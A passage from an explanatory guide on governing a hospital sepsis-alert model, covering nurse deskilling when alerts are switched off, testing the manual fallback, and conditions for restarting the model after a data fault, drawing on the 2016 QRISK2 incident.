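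Even an uncertain loss of skill matters when deciding whether to switch the model off. The invented hospital expects manual screening to catch 20 of its 40 monthly sepsis cases. If nurses have lost a fifth of that ability, about the relative fall in Poland, they will catch 16. The faulty model in the earlier example still caught 18, so switching it off would mean missing two more cases a month, at least until the nurses regained their skill.

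The hospital should therefore test its fallback regularly. In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They do not consider a shift in skills harmful in itself, as long as staff can still cope when the AI fails or misleads them.

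Turning the alerts off for a week on one of the invented hospital's ten wards would give nurses some practice, but that ward would see only about one sepsis case, too few to measure their skill. To measure it, the hospital could give them 40 old cases with the scores hidden and ask which patients they would escalate. If they do much worse than before go-live, they need training before the hospital can rely on the fallback. The same training would help in a cyberattack or a power cut, which could stop the alerts without warning.

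### Terms for restarting

According to Pulse, TPP created new code mappings with HSCIC and the MHRA, and QRISK2 passed an external validation before it returned to SystmOne. TPP also had a strong commercial reason to finish the work. Digital Health News' *TPP contracts under review while QRisk2 issue is resolved* (2016) reports that the Department of Health had told NHS bodies to pause any new contracts with the company until it resolved the problem.

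The invented hospital's committee could require the following before it turns the alerts back on:

- The analyst can name the cause and has shown that the repaired model gives the right scores for patients whose scores were wrong.
- Somebody who did not make the repair has checked it.
- The hospital has a new check that would catch the same fault within a day or two.
- Other models that use the same data have passed the same test. (The MHRA looked into whether the QRISK2 fault affected other tools in SystmOne.)
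- The model has run silently for long enough to test the repair.

For the white-cell fault, a week of silent running would be enough. It would cover about 230 patients, and the analyst would quickly see whether their white-cell counts were reaching the model. Only about nine would have sepsis, too few to measure sensitivity. But the corrected model has already been run on 155 days of records in the look-back, with about 200 sepsis cases, and its sensitivity there should be close to the original 75%.

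If nobody can find out why a model lost accuracy, it needs a full silent trial, just as a retrained model does, because the problem may return. If the investigation shows that the alarm was false, the hospital should restore the alerts the same day, because every extra month on manual screening would mean about four more missed patients.

Clinicians need to know the date from which they can trust the scores again, and the IT department should mark the faulty scores in the record so that nobody relies on them later. The hospital can restart the model before it has traced every patient. QRISK2 was back in use in June 2016, more than a year before practices had to finish their reviews. But old errors are easy to forget once a model is working again, so the committee should keep the look-back on its agenda until someone has reviewed every patient on the list.
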